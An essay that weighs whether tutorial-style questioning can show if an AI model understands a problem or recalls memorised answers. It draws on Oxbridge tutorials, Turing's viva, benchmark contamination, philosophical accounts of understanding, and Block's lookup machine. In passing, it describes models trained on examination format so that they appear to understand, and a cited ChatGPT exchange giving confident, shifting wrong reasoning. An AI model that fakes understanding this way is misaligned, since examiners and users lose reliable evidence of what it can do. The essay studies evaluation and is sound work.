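# Can tutorial-style questioning tell whether an AI system understands a problem or has memorised an answer?

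## The Oxbridge tutorial, the oral examination and the proposal to question machines

Tutorial-style questioning is a form of examination in which each question depends on the candidate's last answer and asks them to give a reason, work out a consequence or consider a changed case. It is named after the tutorials of Oxford and Cambridge, where a tutor discusses prepared work with one to three students at a time, and where a good follow-up question can expose a memorised answer. There is similar uncertainty about language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A model may answer an examination question correctly because it can solve the problem, or because the question and its solution were in its training text. One proposal for telling the two apart is to keep asking follow-up questions, as a tutor does. The philosopher Philipp Koralus has already interviewed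 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in roughly this way.

### What happens in a tutorial

The University of Oxford's *Personalised learning*, a guide for applicants, describes a conversation of about an hour, once or twice a week, between a tutor and two or three students. Each student brings prepared work, usually an essay in the humanities or a problem sheet in the sciences, and must be ready to "present and substantiate" opinions about it. Cambridge calls its version a supervision, and the university's *Undergraduate supervision* gives the group size as one to four students. Oxford students told a commission of inquiry in 1997 that they spent about 13 hours preparing for each tutorial, so the tutor is asking about something the student has worked on for days.

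Will Moore, an Oxford tutor, gave the fullest description of the tutorial hour in a 1968 book, which Palfreyman (2001) quotes at length in *The Oxford Tutorial*. The student reads an essay aloud, the tutor interrupts at will, and detailed comments follow. Moore called this a method that "inquires, probes, scrutinises". He also admitted that almost anything might happen. The pupil might bring no essay, or somebody else's, and some pupils were "lazy and plausible". The wish to catch plausible pupils goes back at least to 1742, when George Turnbull wrote in *Observations upon Liberal Education* that he wanted pupils to speak "from their judgements and not from their memories". Palfreyman (2018) excerpts Turnbull's book in *A Primer for Exploring the Concept of 'The Oxford Tutorial' in Teaching*.

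In an invented example of such questioning, a first-year physics student has correctly written that the water level in a glass stays the same when a floating ice cube melts. The tutor asks why. The student answers that floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. The tutor objects that the part of the cube above the surface must go somewhere too. The student replies that ice takes up more room than the water it came from, so the cube shrinks as it melts. The tutor then asks what would happen in sea water. The student thinks, then says the level would rise a little, because salt water is denser and the ice displaces a smaller volume of it than the fresh meltwater takes up. Finally, the tutor asks what would happen in fresh water if a pebble were frozen inside the cube. The student says the level would fall, because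 the ice had been holding up the pebble, which displaces only its own volume of water once it sinks.

A student who had learnt only the sentence "the level stays the same" would probably repeat it for the sea water and the pebble, and be wrong both times. But a student who had met all three versions in a book of puzzles could answer them correctly without working anything out, so the tutor would have to think of a fourth.

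Some tutors do cross-examine their students, but this is one of several styles, and tutorials are often milder. The University of Oxford advises its tutors to ask what steps a student took, which ideas were hardest, and what the week's problem shows about problems of that type. St Hugh's College, Oxford, describes the best tutorials as "far from being a confrontation".

### Teaching, certifying and predicting

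The proposal to question machines tends to conflate three practices with different purposes. The tutorial mainly teaches. The University of Cambridge tells applicants that its supervisions "aren't assessed" and do not count towards the final grade. A tutor who finds a gap in a student's understanding is supposed to help fill it, and often starts before it is clear where the gap was. One Oxford biochemistry student interviewed for Ashwin's *Variation in Students' Experiences of the 'Oxford Tutorial'* described tutors who ask "rather leading questions" until the student reaches the conclusion they had in mind. This may be good teaching, but it is a poor measurement because nobody can say by the end how much of the answer was the student's.

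A viva voce (Latin for "with the living voice") is an oral examination used to certify candidates. British universities use it mainly for doctorates. The candidate defends a thesis before examiners, who decide whether to recommend the degree and have no duty to help the candidate. Their verdict should be right, and another competent pair of examiners should reach the same one, though how reliable oral examiners are is a separate question.

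The admissions interview is meant to predict how an applicant will cope with three or four years of teaching, so interviewers pick questions the applicant is unlikely to have studied. In Times Higher Education's *Can you answer these Oxford University interview questions?* (2016), interviewers explain several of them. Ian Phillips, a philosopher, asks what is involved in blaming someone. Many applicants begin by suggesting that the blamer must believe the other person did something wrong. Phillips then proposes that blame is nothing more than this belief, and asks for a counter-example, a case where someone holds the belief but does not blame. If the applicant amends the theory, for instance by adding anger or resentment, the search for counter-examples starts again. Rebecca Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, asks what path the middle rung of a ladder traces as the ladder slides down a wall.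 An applicant who gets stuck receives a hint about the triangle formed by the ladder, wall and floor, and may go on to find the answer, a quarter circle. The proposal to question machines calls for changed cases and graded hints like these. However, the article gives no figures on whether applicants who handle them well become better students.

People who question a language model usually want to certify that it understands a problem, or to predict whether a user can rely on it for the next problem, which nobody has written down yet. But the proposal to question machines draws largely on the reputation of the tutorial, where a wrong verdict does little harm because the tutor will see the student again next week.

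### How good is the evidence that tutorials reveal understanding?

The evidence on Oxbridge tutorials is thin. Ashwin found a "paucity of research" on the system, and most of what existed came from tutors. His own study rests on interviews with 28 undergraduates, all volunteers. One account strongly supports the proposal. A second-year psychologist remembered a frightening tutor who would "pick out things you didn't even realise you'd misunderstood" and keep interrogating until the student saw what they were. Most of the others described tutorials differently. Ashwin sorted the students by the most ambitious view of the tutorial that each expressed. Eight said the tutor explains what the student does not know, and another 10 said the tutor shows the student how he or she sees the subject. Only 3 described a joint inquiry that might change both minds. Tutors' views differ as well. Ashwin (2006),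 in *Variation in academics' accounts of tutorials*, interviewed 20 Oxford academics and again found four distinct ideas of what a tutorial is for.

Cambridge has no common standard either. The university's internal paper *An explanation of the Cambridge undergraduate supervision system*, last reviewed in 2022, concedes that there are "no distinct standards" for judging the quality of a supervision. It reports that 4,800 people give nearly 250,000 supervisions a year. About half of these supervisors are postgraduates or early-career researchers, and the compulsory training for postgraduates is a three-hour workshop and some reading. "The Oxbridge tutorial" is therefore not a single test with a known accuracy.

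The scholarly case for the tutorial concerns learning. Balwant and Doon (2021), in *Alternatives to the conventional 'Oxford' tutorial model*, summarise research that links small, student-centred classes with a "deep" approach to study, in which students try to understand the material, and lectures with a "surface" approach of rote memorisation. If that is right, students who expect a tutorial are more likely to study for understanding, but it does not follow that the tutor can tell which of two students did so.

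The one measurement that bears directly on the tutor's judgement comes from German schools. In *Does Teaching Experience Help?*, Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2011) paired 21 biology teachers and 25 university biology students with 46 pupils in their seventh year of school. Each pair discussed a 59-sentence text on blood circulation, sentence by sentence. The researchers separated the pair partway through and again at the end. Each time, the pupil drew and explained the path of blood through the body, and the tutor drew what he or she thought the pupil believed. The researchers scored both from 0 to 11, with 10 and 11 standing for a correct picture.

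At the end, the tutors' versions averaged 10.07 points and the pupils' own averaged 7.93, so the typical tutor credited the pupil with a correct picture that the typical pupil did not have. More conversation did not reduce the overestimate, which was 1.57 points at the break and 2.13 at the end (a difference small enough to be chance), but the tutors' confidence in their own accuracy rose from 2.33 to 2.93 on a four-point scale. The experienced teachers judged no more accurately than the students did, although they had a better sense of how far off they were. Herppich and colleagues suspect that tutors start from their own correct understanding and do not adjust enough for the pupil's.

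These tutors were there to teach a text to children, so the result does not apply directly to a philosophy don looking for flaws in an argument. But it does cast doubt on the idea that close conversation is enough to expose ignorance. In this experiment, ignorance showed when pupils had to draw the whole path and explain it without a tutor in the room to finish their sentences.

A direct test would have half the students learn a model answer by heart and the other half work the answer out, then ask tutors who do not know which students did which to tell them apart. None of these studies did that. Researchers can run such a test on language models because they can train the answers into a model.

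### Turing's viva voce

The idea of giving a machine a viva predates any machine that could have taken one. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. One of the objections Turing answered came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it.

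Turing replied that examiners already use a one-player version of the game, "under the name of viva voce", to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He then imagined the viva of a machine that had written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the witness (Turing's word for the candidate) says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does scan. The witness agrees, but says "nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day". The interrogator then asks whether Dickens's genial Mr Pickwick reminds the witness of Christmas, and the witness says he does, in a way. The interrogator replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The witness doubts that the interrogator is serious,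 and explains that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

The questions are well made. The witness defends the choice of "summer" on grounds of metre, so the interrogator suggests another word that fits the metre. The witness then appeals to a generalisation about what people like, and the interrogator looks for an exception. To reply, the witness has to explain what the generalisation meant. Nobody could have written the question about Christmas before hearing the answer about winter, and this dependence on earlier answers distinguishes a viva from even a very hard list of questions.

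Turing thought Jefferson would no longer call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it kept up answers as "satisfactory and sustained" as these. He supposed Jefferson used the phrase to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on from time to time. Such a recording is pure memorisation and could not answer the question about spring. Memorisation would be harder to detect in a machine that also stored replies to the likely follow-ups. Turing wrote both parts of the dialogue, so it shows what a convincing viva would look like but is no evidence that a machine which passed one would understand poetry. The paper is also now so famous that a present-day language model was very probably trained on the dialogue and could recite the witness's answers.

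### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to predict how a piece of text will continue. Training sets the numbers. The program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this an immense number of times. Whatever the finished model keeps of the passages is spread through the numbers rather than stored as text it can look up, and so is any general method that helped it predict many passages. The model may reproduce a text that occurred often word for word, and it may also learn a procedure such as carrying digits in addition. A correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model recalled a text or applied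 a procedure.

Developers then usually train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to respond in a similar manner. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can use this method to reward correct results, but also patient explanations, graceful admissions of error, or anything else that can be scored.

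To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The questions have to stay the same for scores to be comparable, so they leak over time as people publish them, discuss them and post solutions, and developers collect those pages with the rest of their training data. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination, and it need not involve cheating. A student who has seen an exam paper beforehand generally knows it, but a model's developers may be unable to tell which of many billions of pages contained a given question. A high score on a contaminated benchmark can come from ability, memory or both, and the score does not show how much comes from each.

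### The argument for questioning

Follow-up questions seem to avoid this difficulty, because nobody can leak a question that does not exist until the candidate has spoken. This argument has four premises.

1. Understanding brings abilities that memorised answers lack, such as explaining an answer, applying it to a new case, saying what would change it, and finding errors in it.
2. Follow-up questions call on those abilities.
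3. A candidate without them will fail visibly.
4. The candidate has not been prepared for the questioning itself.

If all four hold, a candidate who keeps answering well understands the problem. Failing a question is much weaker evidence that a candidate doesn't understand, since nerves or a misheard word can cause it, and a model can presumably also fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding.

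Follow-up questions can also be answered from memory. A candidate asked "Why?" about the ice cube can recite the textbook sentence about floating bodies, which is as easy to learn as the answer it supports. The sea water question is a better test, provided that the candidate has not met it before. A tutor can guess whether a student who has read a few dozen books on the subject has met it, but guessing is much harder with a model trained on a large part of everything ever put online.

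The German tutors discussed a whole text with their pupils and still overestimated how much the pupils understood, which suggests that questioning does not always make a failure to understand visible. A language model is trained to produce plausible continuations, so its answers give a sympathetic examiner even more material from which to infer understanding that may not be there.

Students prepare for their questioners. Moore remarked that the student "soon learns the teacher's mind", and Oxford itself publishes sample interview questions with notes on what the interviewers hope to hear. But a student has perhaps 13 hours before the next tutorial, and there are too many possible follow-up questions to rehearse. For most people, the easiest way to appear to understand a subject through an hour of unpredictable questions is to understand it. That is probably much of the reason the tutorial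 works as a test, but it may not be true of a machine. Developers can put a model through more practice examinations than any student could sit in a lifetime, and reward it each time for the sort of reply that examiners like. Training on the style and sequence of an examination, rather than its subject matter, is format training. A model with enough of it might give reasons, answer objections and concede exceptions in the right order, and still be unable to solve the problem under discussion.

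## What it means to understand a problem and what it means to memorise an answer

The first premise of the argument for questioning is that understanding a problem brings abilities that memorising an answer does not. Philosophers have listed these abilities, and computer scientists have based tests for machines on similar ones. Memorisation needs to be defined as carefully as understanding, because a candidate can memorise a sentence, a recipe or a whole method, and each takes a different question to detect.

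### Understanding as a set of abilities

Knowing a fact can take almost no effort. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person learns that it is raining just by looking, and may have no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding is harder to gain and involves making connections, such as between the spilt coffee and the knee that knocked the table. A person can know the right explanation without understanding it. A student who trusts a tutor may learn both the answer about the melting ice cube and the textbook reason for it, and still be unable to use either.

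The philosopher Alison Hills described what such a student lacks in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose that one fact, q, is the reason for another, p. Hills holds that someone who understands why p can, in the right circumstances, do six things:

1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p.
2. Explain why p in his or her own words.
3. Conclude p from q.
4. Draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, from a fact that resembles q.
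5. Give q as the explanation of p.
6. Give the matching explanation in a similar case.

Four of the six abilities concern only the original case, so a student could rehearse them. The fourth and sixth need a new case, such as the ice cube in sea water. The tutor can describe the salt water and ask what will happen to the water level, or say that the level rose and ask why. Hills thinks of the abilities as a kind of control, in that a person who grasps how two facts are related can manipulate the relationship.

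James Woodward reached a similar test through the theory of scientific explanation. Woodward (1997) argues that a good explanation shows both that the result was to be expected and how it would have changed if the starting conditions had been different. One of Woodward's examples is a derivation of an electric field's strength, which can also be used to find the strength under other conditions. Woodward called the questions such an explanation can answer "what if things had been different" questions. The account is about explanations, not the people who give them, but an examiner can use it to decide what to ask next. The tutor's questions about sea water and the pebble were of this kind. An examiner can also ask about a glass of a different shape, which leaves the answer the same, because a candidate who has noticed that every earlier follow-up changed the answer may wrongly change it again.

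According to Sullivan's *Understanding*, there is "considerable agreement" among philosophers of knowledge that abilities like these are part of understanding why something is so. Sullivan disputes the further claim that they are practical know-how, but an examiner would ask the same questions either way. The four abilities named in the argument for questioning can therefore serve as a definition of understanding for an examination. Hills's list covers explaining an answer and applying it to new cases, and Woodward's questions cover saying what would change it. The fourth ability, detecting errors, goes with following an explanation, since a person who follows one should notice where it goes wrong.

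Some philosophers think that understanding takes more than abilities. Grasping a connection seems to be something people consciously experience, and a machine might have the abilities without the experience. Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, but that doesn't settle whether a being with no experience at all could understand. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, requires that the agent be responsible for having its skills, and a model might not meet this requirement if its developers deserved all the credit. It may also matter how a candidate produces its answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply at every point in a conversation, and few people would say that it understands. These views may be right about the word "understanding", but a candidate that lacked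 only consciousness or responsibility for its skills would pass any tutorial and be just as reliable on the next problem. Experiments can answer the separate question of whether questioning can detect the abilities.

### Two tests designed for machines

Understanding is always of a particular subject, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, start from this observation and define a subject as a scope, meaning a set of questions with a probability attached to each. Every answer receives a mark from 0, for a ridiculous answer, to 1. "I don't know" is a legitimate answer. It would be ridiculous as a reply to 1 + 1, but excellent as a reply to P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

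A candidate understands the scope if its average mark reaches a passing grade, for instance 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a very small limit. Most benchmarks have no such limit. They count only right answers, so a near miss scores the same as a ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham treat ridiculous answers as a sign that something is missing, but they allow for the odd lapse because people who understand a subject have them too. They set the limit by choosing how many questions a candidate should probably be able to answer without giving a ridiculous answer. If the chance of one is r per question, the chance of none in 100 questions is (1 − r)^100. For that to be at least 95%, r can be no more than about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

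An examiner cannot ask every question in a large scope, so has to draw a random sample. If a candidate averages 0.9 on 100 questions, its true average is above 0.81, with 95% confidence. Showing that a candidate almost never gives ridiculous answers takes far more questions. If it gives them at a rate r, the probability that none appear in n questions is (1 − r)^n, which drops below 5% only once r is greater than about 3/n. So even 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer show only that the rate is under about 0.3%, which is six times the limit of 0.05%. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions to test the average mark and 10,000 to test the rate of ridiculous answers. They estimate that the larger test would cost six figures if people marked the answers at $10 each.

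A tutor has time for only a few dozen questions, but these might reveal a lot if the tutor asks "why?". The best formal case I know of for doing so is Leyton-Brown and Shoham's account of explanations, in which a candidate who explains how to multiply has in effect answered every multiplication question at once. Suppose that half the scope is multiplication and half is literature. Once the candidate has given a sound procedure for multiplying, the examiner can ask about literature alone, and each question can be worth as much as four drawn from the whole scope.

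It assumes, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge, that the candidate actually used the procedure it describes and would use that procedure reliably wherever it applies. As an example of what can go wrong, they give a November 2023 conversation with ChatGPT. They asked which of two events started first, but had not given it enough facts to tell. ChatGPT gave a wrong order with step-by-step reasons, and when they asked if it was sure, it gave a different wrong order with new reasons.

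The statistical guarantee also requires the examiner to draw each question independently of the others. A tutor chooses each question based on the last answer, and so can go straight to a weak point but loses the guarantee. Leyton-Brown and Shoham leave to future research conversations that turn up relevant questions nobody had anticipated. They concluded in 2024 that language models understood only trivial scopes, such as capital cities, but that is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

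Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, rank questions by depth instead of sampling them. They study algorithms, which are exact step-by-step procedures. One of their two examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which divides the larger by the smaller, repeats with the smaller number and the remainder, and stops when the remainder is zero. At level 1, a candidate gets simple cases right, such as 24 and 15, where the answer is 3. At level 2 it shows every step, and at level 3 it writes out the whole procedure, for instance as code. Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could do all of this.

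Level 4 requires an explanation suited to a particular listener, or an example with a stated property, such as the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55 (the answer is 34). Level 5 changes the procedure or the input. One question at this level is whether doubling the larger number always makes the calculation longer. It doesn't, because 3 and 2 take two divisions while 6 and 2 take one.

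To test the scale, Reid and Vempala gave 34 students five questions each, either on Euclid's method or on the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the greatest flow through a network whose links have limited capacity. They analysed the answers of 23 students, 10 doctoral and 13 undergraduate, leaving out those who said they did not understand the algorithm or who completed less than half the questions. Scores fell steadily from the first question to the fifth. The doctoral students did better than the undergraduates on the last two questions, with no clear difference on the first three. A scale that measures depth of understanding should produce this pattern, though the sample was small.

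Three OpenAI models then took randomised versions of the survey, 30 on each algorithm. GPT-4 and GPT-4o beat the older GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 came close to the doctoral students overall, but the students did better at level 5. The models were better at writing code than at working through a calculation, while the students were better at the calculation. Reid and Vempala suggest this is because code for famous algorithms is so common in training text. If so, a level 3 answer is much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. Some researchers use the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model lacks understanding but passes questions that would show it in a person.

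One question asked the students and the models for a network in which Ford-Fulkerson finds exactly six augmenting paths, which are routes that can carry more flow. Six of the nine students answered correctly by describing six separate routes side by side, and the other three did not attempt it. None of the models' networks worked, and the ones that Reid and Vempala reviewed allowed at most five paths. The students knew what the algorithm does and built a network to fit, probably without running it in their heads. Newer models may well get this right, although the paper may be in their training data.

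### Four grades of memorisation

Reid and Vempala argue that the models cannot simply have recalled their answers to the calculations, because the numbers were random and the exact questions were almost certainly new. This rules out recall of the question, but a candidate may have memorised something more general. For example, in a school problem, one tap fills a bath in 20 minutes and another in 30, and candidates must work out how long the two take together. Four candidates might all reply "12 minutes" but have stored quite different things.

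| What the candidate has stored | Follow-up question that defeats it | Likely reply | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of the question, with "12 minutes" | One pump fills a tank in 20 minutes and another in 30. How long do they take together? | A guess | 12 minutes |
| The problem in any wording, with "12 minutes" | What if the taps take 10 and 15 minutes? | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
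| A solution template: multiply the two times and divide by their sum | What if the plug is out as well, and the drain alone empties a full bath in 60 minutes? | A guess, or 327 minutes | 15 minutes |
| A general method: work out the share of the job done each minute, then add or subtract | One shirt dries in 20 minutes and another in 30. How long do they take on the same line? | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |

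The template gives the steps of the general method without the reasons for them. The first tap fills 1/20 of the bath each minute and the second fills 1/30, so together they fill 1/12 each minute and take 12 minutes. For two taps, multiplying the times and dividing by their sum always gives the same answer. The template doesn't work with a drain because it has no place for a third number. A candidate who multiplies all three times and divides by their sum gets about 327 minutes. The general method still works because the drain's rate can be subtracted: 1/20 + 1/30 − 1/60 = 1/15, so the bath takes 15 minutes to fill.

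A candidate who has learnt to add rates without learning why will get the question about the shirts wrong. Rates add when two things share one job, but each shirt dries on its own. An examiner could also ask what must be true of the taps for the method to work. A good answer is that neither tap runs more slowly when the other is open, and that if they did, the bath would take longer than 12 minutes to fill.

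Memorisation, in the sense of producing a stored answer without being able to work it out, clearly covers the first two rows. The template is a borderline case, since someone who has learned it can work out new answers within a narrow family of problems. Learning a method is hardly memorising an answer. Schools spend years teaching pupils methods, and pupils may still not know when to use them. Asking whether a model has memorised something is therefore incomplete without specifying what it is supposed to have memorised.

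A correct answer to one of these follow-ups rules out only the kinds of memorisation that could not have produced it. A candidate who says "6 minutes" has more than a memorised "12 minutes", but may have only the template. The test also works only if the candidate has not seen the questions before, and a model has very probably read some version of the old puzzle about drying clothes.

### Students who do not fit the contrast

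A student can memorise a proof and also understand it. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction supposes that it is a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even, and therefore b is even too, which means the fraction was not in lowest terms. Suppose a student recites this word for word from memory, and the tutor asks why the same argument doesn't prove that the square root of 4 is not a fraction. The student shows that they understand the proof by working out that a² = 4b² still makes a even, but that writing a as 2c gives c² = b², which doesn't determine whether b is even.

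A model trained on a benchmark question may still be able to solve it, so evidence of memorisation is not evidence against understanding. The examiner only needs to find out whether the candidate can do the other things that understanding requires, not where the first answer came from.

Other candidates understand but explain badly. A pupil may solve every version of the bath problem and refuse to add up the shirts, but explain only that "you just see how much they do in a minute". Hills's list includes explaining in one's own words, so this pupil falls short on one ability out of six. Reid and Vempala's marking scheme is harsher. It divides the marks for an explanation equally between accuracy, fit to the audience and intuitiveness, so an explanation that is accurate but dull and badly pitched earns a third of them. That is reasonable for choosing a teacher, but it mixes skill at explaining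 with understanding of the algorithm. An examiner can be fairer to a candidate who explains badly by asking them to predict a result, build an example or find the mistake in somebody else's solution. The same tasks can check whether a candidate who explains well also understands.

### Proofs that nobody had written before

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so confirming that it is correct does not require a sympathetic examiner.

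Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the training data contained no proof for the model to recall. Luck is also implausible, because a model could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question but not a long proof in which every step has to hold. This excludes the first two grades of memorisation. The template is also unlikely, at least in any simple form. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson, her husband, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike the codes that researchers in the field normally use.

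A model can recall hundreds of theorems and still have to work out how to combine them, as human mathematicians do. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked the proof by machine in four ways, found no error, and listed the published results it draws on. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach before Claude overtook him, so some of the credit for the idea is his.

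The claim that a problem has no earlier answer on record also needs checking, because the record is incomplete. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of the same hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Masullo wrote it without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining it for months. There is no sign that Claude had seen it, but developers can search only the texts they have. An examiner who relies on a problem being new should therefore ask who else has been working on it and where they have put their drafts.

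The new proofs show that at least some language models can solve problems they have not seen solved. They do not give a success rate, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failures. First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, gave a fairer sample. Mathematicians chose 10 intermediate results from their own unreleased papers, so the questions were fixed before any model tried them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all 10, and five of its proofs appeared to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Models have improved greatly since then, but the design is still useful because the examiner knows the answer and the candidate has had no chance to read it.

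A proof is also only part of what Hills would ask for. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, crediting Aaronson with the idea, wrote that anyone who solved P versus NP would need no further evidence of understanding the theory of computing. That problem is still open, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on 23 November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's claim is persuasive about people, because a person could hardly get that far without learning to explain and apply the theory. It is less certain for a model, which may be able to prove a theorem without having those other abilities. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that she could not read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state the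 key properties of one component, it put them together from claims scattered through the paper. This answered her follow-up question well, but a careful reader of the paper could have done the same without having found the proof.

The proofs also don't show how a model arrives at its other answers. A model that can prove a new theorem can presumably solve the bath problem, but it may still reply "12 minutes" from memory, as a mathematician might. The model that proved the theorem may also not be the one a user is questioning. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), that model was not available to the public. Its success is weak evidence about a smaller or cheaper model from the same company, which the user would have to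 question separately.

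## Whether any conversation could rule out stored answers

Most people who want to know whether a model understands a problem have no new theorem to test it with. They can only question it, and a sceptic can always say that the model had stored the follow-up answers as well as the first. An examiner could use the viva Turing imagined to expose a recording of one sonnet, but it is less clear how they could expose a recording that contained a reply to every possible question.

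### Block's lookup machine

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched a machine that replies with stored answers. Ned Block developed the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever a questioner says.

1. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
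2. In some of these conversations, everything that one of the two says is sensible. A large enough team could in principle write all of these down.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It then searches for conversations that begin with those two lines and the examiner's next sentence, and so on.
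4. The machine would have a sensible reply to anything the examiner could type, so it would pass any examination of up to an hour.
5. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". The people who wrote the replies supplied all the intelligence in them.
6. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a candidate produces its replies.

The fifth premise is the most open to dispute. Block supports it with the story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but this is no evidence that he is good at chess. The lookup machine similarly passes on replies that other people wrote in advance.

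One objection is that the list would be impossibly long. Block roughly estimated that it would contain 10^1500 conversations, assuming an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences and 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Another objection is that an examiner could keep going past the hour. Block replied that people have limits too, and that few could pass a test lasting 90 years.

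These are good replies in a dispute about the concept of intelligence. But an examiner wants to know whether an actual candidate could be such a machine, and the length of the list matters a great deal to that question.

### An examination as an interactive proof

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but argues in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that an examination can rule it out with near certainty. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another of a claim by answering unpredictable questions. Some chance of error always remains, but it shrinks rapidly as the questions go on.

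In Shieber's example, Peter claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, not one network drawn in two ways. The networks are too big for Victoria to check this. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its points, and asks Peter which one she started with. If the networks differ, Peter can work out the answer every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both, so he can only guess. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

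Shieber uses similar reasoning to infer from the replies an examiner hears how the candidate would have replied to other questions. Suppose a candidate counts as capable if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. The examiner picks k conversations at random and passes any candidate that replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. The probability that an incapable candidate passes is then less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

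A machine that stored only the replies it actually gave would need space proportional to the length of the examination, but one that stored replies for half of all possible examinations would need space that grows exponentially with that length. If the examination is long enough, the larger store would not fit in the universe.

This reasoning holds only if the examiner can ask about anything and the candidate does not know the questions in advance. A candidate that has seen the questions needs to store only one path through Block's list, which takes up almost no space. Shieber points out that a transcript therefore convinces only the person who asked the questions. Other readers cannot tell whether it is what computer scientists call a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the machine handles well. Anyone reading a published interview with a language model has the same problem.

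Like Leyton-Brown and Shoham's guarantee, the error formula holds only if the examiner draws the conversations independently and at random. Shieber notes that adapting later tests to earlier results can, in theory, make errors rarer. But a tutor who favours certain questions may make errors more common.

### How long a store would last

A literal table of stored answers needs an entry for every form the questioning could take. If each character carries h bits of information, n characters can take about 2^(hn) forms. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per character, the same as a coin toss, because the preceding text usually leaves few likely choices. At that rate, 10 characters of questioning need about 1,000 entries, 20 need about a million, and 400 need about 2.6 × 10^120.

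Physicists' work on gravity suggests that the observable universe can hold about 10^120 bits. Even if each stored answer took only one bit, a table that filled the universe would run out after about 400 characters of questioning, or 80 words. This is only an illustration, because it treats all likely questions of a given length as equally likely, and one-bit replies are implausibly short. But allowing 500 bits for each reply lowers the limit by only nine characters.

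Shieber's main estimate allows for a larger table. It divides the universe into cells about 10^−35 metres across, the smallest scale at which anything can be stored under current physics, and gives each cell one bit. The total is 10^184 bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10^200. A table of that size could cover about 670 characters of conversation, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech at 200 words a minute. Stores of other sizes could cover the following lengths of conversation, assuming the same speed and five characters to a word.

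| Store | Bits | Characters | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model made of a trillion numbers, at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10^13 | 44 | 9 | 3 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with 10^12 bits in each cubic centimetre | 1.7 × 10^28 | 94 | 19 | 6 seconds |
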